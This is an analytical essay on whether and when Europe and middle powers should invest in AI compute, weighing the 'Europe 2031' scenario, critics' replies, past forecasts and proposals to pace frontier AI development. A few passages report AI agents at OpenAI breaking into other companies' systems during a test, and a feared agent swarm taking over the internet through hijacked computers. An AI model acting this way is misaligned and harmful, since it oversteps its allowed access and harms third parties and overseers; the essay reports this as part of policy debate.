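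In a summary written in its co-authors' own names, *Europe 2031* warns that Europe will lose the ability to shape its future unless it starts now, but it gives no final date and says "we believe Europe’s course can still be changed." Brookings also wants a start now but rejects the idea that success must come within months. The last date to decide depends on how long a project takes, though the calculation does not support much delay. If positions are fixed by 2030, summer 2026 was too late to start a four-year project, early enough for a three-year one and more than two years early for a one-year one.

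Europe's decisions since then have been mostly preparatory. A week before the scenario appeared, the Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years and speed up permits. It was still a proposal in September. The EU then joined Pax Silica, postponed the high-risk duties and invited bids for the gigafactories. According to Brookings, planned public funding for the gigafactories had fallen from €20 billion to at most €10 billion.

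France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned to set up a well-funded non-profit AI laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative, by the end of March 2026. According to *Europe 2031*, it did not exist by then because money was short and the advisers disagreed about what it should research. Schaefer describes a broader, continuing split between Europeans who want to move faster on AI to stay relevant and those who think this would sacrifice safety and sovereignty.

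In the scenario, the French and German leaders announce a large package in September 2026. In reality, EU leaders first discussed AI in depth in Dublin in mid-November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission estimated that technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment and promised a financing proposal. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

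How much of this can take effect by 2030 depends on how quickly the EU legislates. If the Cloud and AI Development Act moved as fast as the postponement of the high-risk duties, it would be in force in February 2027. If it took as long as the AI Act did, it would be in force in September 2029. *Europe 2031* calls for three-month permits, which are not a settled part of the proposal. If the final law allowed them, the first data centres to benefit would open between May 2028 and May 2029 in the fast case, and between December 2030 and December 2031 in the slow one.

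The time needed to arrange financing has a similar range. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, and new sources of revenue also need national ratification. During the pandemic, the EU proposed a joint recovery fund in May 2020 and sold its first bonds 13 months later, in June 2021. At that pace, a proposal in February 2027 would bring in money around March 2028. Data centres that took another 18 months to build would open in September 2029, four months before the deadline.

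## Acting now, waiting, or slowing AI development

A government that wants new data centres running by 2030 has to commit the money before it can know whether competitive positions will be fixed by then. It may waste the money if it spends now, or act too late if it waits for better evidence. Some AI developers and their employees want to be able to slow AI development, which could give everyone longer to decide.

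### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that competitive positions become fixed soon, and that a country that acts late would then lose 100 points. Suppose also that acting early prevents this whole loss but means giving up 10 points whether or not positions become fixed. Acting early then gains 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points on average, but there is an 80% chance that the country gives up 10 points and gets no benefit.

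Now suppose that in a year the country will know for certain which case it is in. If it waits, it spends the 10 points only when it needs to, but the delay destroys a fraction d of the benefit. On average, waiting gains

0.2 × (100 × (1 − d) − 10) = 18 − 20d

Acting now gains 10 points. Waiting gains 18 if the delay does no damage and 10 if d is 0.4, so waiting is better only if a year's delay destroys less than 40% of the benefit.

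For a chance p, a cost C and a loss L, the threshold for d is (1 − p)C / (pL). It falls quickly as the danger becomes more likely:

| Chance that positions are soon fixed | Average gain from acting now | Waiting is better if delay destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | any amount |
| 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 20% | 10 | 40% |
| 35% | 25 | 19% |
| 50% | 40 | 10% |

A perfect signal is unrealistic. If the evidence after a year were right only 80% of the time, the country would miss some real dangers and act on some false alarms. Waiting would then gain 12.8 − 16d, which beats acting now only if the delay destroys less than 17.5% of the benefit. Early action may also work badly. If it prevented only half the loss, acting now would gain nothing on average.

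People dispute all of these inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, would presumably put the chance well below 20%, while *Europe 2031* reads as if it were much higher. The loss is small if cheap models remain good enough for most work, as Furman's comparison with fast cars implies, and enormous if a country without the best models loses its independence. The cost includes side effects such as greater dependence on American suppliers. A year may also not bring much clarity, since the standard measure of AI's time horizon stopped working for the best models in 2026.

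How much harm a delay does depends mostly on the measure, because some take much longer to prepare than others. With a 2030 deadline, waiting a year can eliminate the entire benefit of a three-year building project, but almost none of the benefit of negotiating access to foreign models.

A country can often also pay for part of a project now and decide on the rest later. Suppose that a year's delay would destroy 60% of the benefit, and that waiting gains 6 points while acting now gains 10. For 2 points, the country can obtain permits and a grid connection in advance, so that a year's delay destroys only 20% of the benefit. After a year, it spends the other 8 points only if the danger is real. This gains 0.2 × (80 − 8) − 2 = 12.4 points, more than acting now or simply waiting. Preparing in advance works when it is cheap compared with the whole project and takes up much of the project's time,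 as with data centres that wait years for electricity.

### Reasons for haste and reasons for caution

The main argument for acting now is that waiting too long would be a worse mistake than acting unnecessarily. A rich country can recover from a wasted investment, but by definition it cannot undo a fixed position within ten years at a bearable cost. Slow institutions strengthen this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

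Some early investments in new technology have succeeded. Taiwan invested in chipmaking in the early 1980s and China in electric vehicles in the 2010s, before either could be sure of a market. But Japan's ten-year programme to build "fifth-generation" computers designed for AI, which began in 1982, failed. Ordinary computers soon overtook these specialised machines, and countries that had never built any suffered no lasting harm.

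The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of deciding when to act in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The European Commission faced the early problem when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. A public service that has rebuilt its work around one American supplier's AI agents may soon face the later one, with any change being slow and expensive.

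Collingridge's dilemma therefore supports neither haste nor delay by itself. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that favours short contracts and software that can run on several suppliers' models. It counts against a very large data-centre programme that pays off only if demand for one kind of computing keeps growing.

Urgency can also speed up the race that people fear. The United States, Britain and the European Community all answered Japan's fifth-generation project with computing programmes of their own. According to an essay published by Kritik Bakis, if China is not already racing to build superintelligence, it would start "overnight" once the United States got there first. In the worked example, such a reaction would raise the 20% itself, an effect the calculation leaves out. This objection applies mainly to the United States and China, since a decision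 by a country like Portugal to build data centres would hardly change China's plans.

### The dispute over Europe 2031

Most critics of *Europe 2031* agree that Europe has been too slow, but they object to its proposals. Its target of 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031 amounts to about 56 gigawatts. Running continuously, data centres of that size would use about 490 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as Germany uses. American cloud companies would probably own much of the equipment.

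In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the author and strategy adviser Jo Caudron argues that the harder Europe tries to close the gap in this way, the more it depends on the United States. *Europe 2031* asks for guaranteed access to American models and for data centres under European jurisdiction. Caudron replies that nobody can give such a guarantee, because American systems remain subject to American law wherever they run. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 supports him, since it covered foreign users inside and outside the United States. So does the scenario's own plot, in which the American government halves Europe's allocation in 2029, when compute becomes scarce and a guarantee would matter.

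Caudron wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful models and concentrate on using AI well. He compares those models to a Ferrari in Paris, where delivery bikes and minibuses are more useful, and says that the previous generation is enough for the vast majority of tasks. For everyday office work, this is plausible because open-weight models are only a short time behind the most powerful ones. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. Caudron also claims that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. But the United States withheld two models from foreigners for more than two weeks without causing such a collapse, so milder forms of pressure are clearly possible.

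In *Running the Wrong Race*, a commentary for the National University of Singapore's AI Institute, Eric Orlowski agrees that Europe announces investments as if it had already raised the money. He rejects the idea of a single race because AI includes robotics, industrial systems, scientific tools and public services as well as general models, and a country can be behind in one of these and competitive in another. He also points out that nearly everything important in the scenario happens in Paris, Berlin and Brussels, among the institutions whose failures it describes.

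Orlowski would let groups of member states lead where they are strong, as Estonia is in digital government and the Netherlands is in semiconductors. His model is the European Space Agency, whose members share some commitments and choose which other programmes to join. This could shorten preparation, because a project would not have to wait for all 27 governments. It would not end the shortage of chips, which European robotics companies also need.

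Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher, objects to the form of Europe 2031's argument in a response on the Effective Altruism Forum. She thinks a gripping story hides assumptions that people should debate openly. An equally plausible story might show Europe lowering its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres while American companies kept control of the models. In another, new methods might leak so quickly that access to the newest models hardly mattered. Weiler also worries that more data centres in Europe could speed up AI development everywhere.

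A commenter defends *Europe 2031* by comparing it to a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report, arguing that a scenario only has to get people to act and that this one has increased debate. The commenter adds that the scenario deliberately covers only how Europe can keep its ability to act, and that Europe needs this ability before it can do anything about concentrated power or unsafe AI. Weiler accepts much of this but replies that the method matters as well as the aim, since a huge building programme could strengthen the same American companies. One of the scenario's authors confirmed to her that such a programme is broadly its main message.

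The fire-alarm defence is a good answer to complaints that the story is one-sided, but it doesn't justify the 15% target, which would commit Europe to one expensive response. A compute forecast and a separate summary by the same authors were published in support of the target, and Weiler finds both more careful than the story. But their explanation of how Europe could reach 15% is better than their explanation of why 15% would give it leverage over Washington.

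Another commenter asks why the scenario treats ASML mainly as something for Washington to seize, when both superpowers depend on it. This pessimistic view is partly justified, because stopping ASML's exports would hurt the United States slowly, while Washington can cut off access to a model within hours. But Europe could use ASML to bargain now, years before any new data centre opens.

### How earlier deadlines turned out

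Warnings that a few years will decide the AI contest are not new. Four influential ones made predictions that people can now partly check.

| Source | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government plan, 2017 | Some Chinese AI leads the world by 2025, and China is the main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | China leads in open-weight models, but its best models are months behind American ones |
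| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends do not change | The United States is still ahead, with more than four years to go |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026, AGI plausible by 2027, a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | The largest AI data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts; there is no AGI and no such project |
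| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | AI excels at mathematics and coding but still fails at open-ended research |

None of the forecasts has reached its final date, so only their intermediate predictions can be checked. The predictions about physical inputs were the most accurate. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the 2026 cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars, and the New Carlisle cluster cost $35 billion. China wanted its core AI industry to be worth 400 billion yuan by 2025, and it was already worth about 580 billion in 2023, according to official figures. Neither result shows who will lead in the long run.

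The American commission's warning is harder to judge because the government acted on part of it. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for chip factories, and the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The commission also wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Federal spending fell far short of that, but private investment grew far beyond what the commission had asked of the government. If China has not overtaken the United States by 2031, the reason may be that the warning was wrong or that the response to it worked.

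Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, already contained the core of Anthropic's later argument. He wrote that the United States might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips. Two months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which it defined as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt that date.

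Anthropic's later statements allow more time. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the critical period was very likely to fall "within those next several years". The May paper dates the results of decisions made in 2026 to 2028. The statements from January 2025 and May 2026 therefore both put the decisive moment about two years away. They concern slightly different events, so they are not a single forecast that slipped. They are still a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a weaker reason to distrust the predicted direction, since AI did become much more capable in the meantime.

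### Choices that suit several futures

If nobody can predict which future is coming, a government can look for measures that would help in most of them. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. This gives four worlds, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

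Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a few build systems that others cannot copy, because large amounts of compute bring large gains and the companies have learned to block distillation. The United States then has the power and the motive to ration access, and the restrictions of June 2026 were an early, small-scale example. A middle power's best hope may be to control something that American AI companies need, so that the US government hesitates to cut off its access.

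If cheap models stay close to the best ones, suppliers probably couldn't put much pressure on their customers, and countries would compete mainly on how well they use AI. Fast progress would then leave countries little time to retrain people and reorganise companies. If the best models are far ahead but progress is slow, a country that loses access to them would probably have longer to find a substitute.

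Current evidence does not place the world firmly in any of the four. Followers are only four to ten months behind, but if the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic spread to all the leading developers, a six-month lag would soon equal a year of progress at the old rate. Winter-Levy notes that the variables are connected, since progress that depends on huge amounts of compute tends to be fast and to favour the leader.

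Winter-Levy considers control over a step in the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. That is sound advice for countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already control such steps. Other countries cannot easily follow it. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV lithography into a commercial product, so a country starting from nothing in 2027 would not have a comparable position by 2030. Where the best choice is unclear, Winter-Levy recommends gathering information, keeping options open and insuring against the worst outcomes.

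CFG's *The future of AI* illustrates what such insurance might include. In its "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of good data stops progress in late 2026 and investors lose interest. One version ends with cheap, useful AI almost everywhere. In the other, a final training run succeeds after all, and a rival publishes a similar model. A research group breaks its safeguards, unprotected versions spread online, and criminals use them for a wave of attacks. Better cyber defences would help in the second version and do no harm in the first. A country that had just spent hundreds of billions on data centres would regret it in the first version. AI progress has not stalled as it does in this scenario, but an investment slump later in the decade remains possible.

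The essay published by Kritik Bakis applies the same method to the United States. It describes eight possible worlds, based on whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is really racing. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project might be worth considering in the world where superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. Energy, skilled people, basic research, manufacturing and allies would be useful in most of the eight. This is a strong argument against organising national policy around a crash programme alone, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend on each of the other items.

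### Slowing development to gain time

If the leading developers worked at half their present speed for two years, new abilities would arrive a year later. If competitive positions depend on those abilities, the positions would also become fixed a year later, and a country could start a three-year project in January 2028 and still finish before then.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee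 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that without this groundwork, companies and governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim. The proposal resembles the cheap preparation in the worked example, because methods of checking what a developer is doing cost little and take time to invent.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies find it hard to slow down alone. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each does better by continuing at full speed, whatever its rivals do. After OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into other companies' systems during a test, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to prepare.

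In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the OpenAI incident showed what uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that with today's models "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

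His plan has three steps. Each company first gives independent evaluators the access an employee has, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because competition law may forbid some agreements. Finally, democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The evaluators could weaken the prisoner's dilemma by exposing companies that cheat, but punishing those companies would require a law or a binding contract.

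### Anthropic's two aims

Four months earlier, Anthropic had asked Washington to help build a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. That request is consistent with slowing the leaders, because if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the Americans can gain only about as much time as their lead before Chinese companies catch up. A lead of one or two years would be long enough for Amodei's extra year or two, but the present lead is too short. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown might gain somewhat more time than the lead itself, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from.

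Amodei needs China's cooperation for a global slowdown. But Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. China would be agreeing to limits that protect its rival's advantage.

Beijing objected on those grounds. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports the state newspaper's claim that Amodei wanted to use technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" against China. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. China has an interest in weaker chip controls, but it is right that the offer is flawed. Amodei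 has acknowledged part of the problem, calling a Chinese refusal to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan.

President Trump objected for the opposite reason. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he called proposals for a government slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". If both governments believe this, neither will accept a limit unless it can verify that the other is complying. The AI dialogue they announced later that month could help with verification, but it doesn't set any limits on AI development.

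### What the companies have done so far

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic was in tension with Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, so the delay is a real concession if rivals don't match it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, while smaller experiments continue.

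The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, and its shares rose by 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, but they might react differently to a delay of a year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try one such limit by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Amodei suggests that a law could start with 60 to 90 days.

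The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. If a company produces a better research model every 120 days and all progress stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow its progress by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. In practice, research would continue with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. The wait would matter most if AI came to do nearly all the research, because feedback could then widen a lead fastest.

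The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Support from both companies makes an agreement between them more likely, but it is also a reason for some suspicion, because rules that slow everyone suit companies already ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes the different criticism that Anthropic, by competing for the lead to set a good example on safety, also gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

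Slowing development could change the ranking as well as delay when it becomes fixed. Amodei wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The leaders would reach those levels first, so followers could gain on them for a while. Once followers reached the same levels, testing and security costs would burden small developers more than large ones, and a strict licence could keep newcomers out.

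None of these proposals limits how many chips companies may buy or how many customers they may sign up. During a slowdown, the leading companies could serve more customers with computing power they had meant for training, and spend the revenue on more data centres. A middle power would have longer to prepare for more capable AI, but its share of the world's computing power could keep falling.
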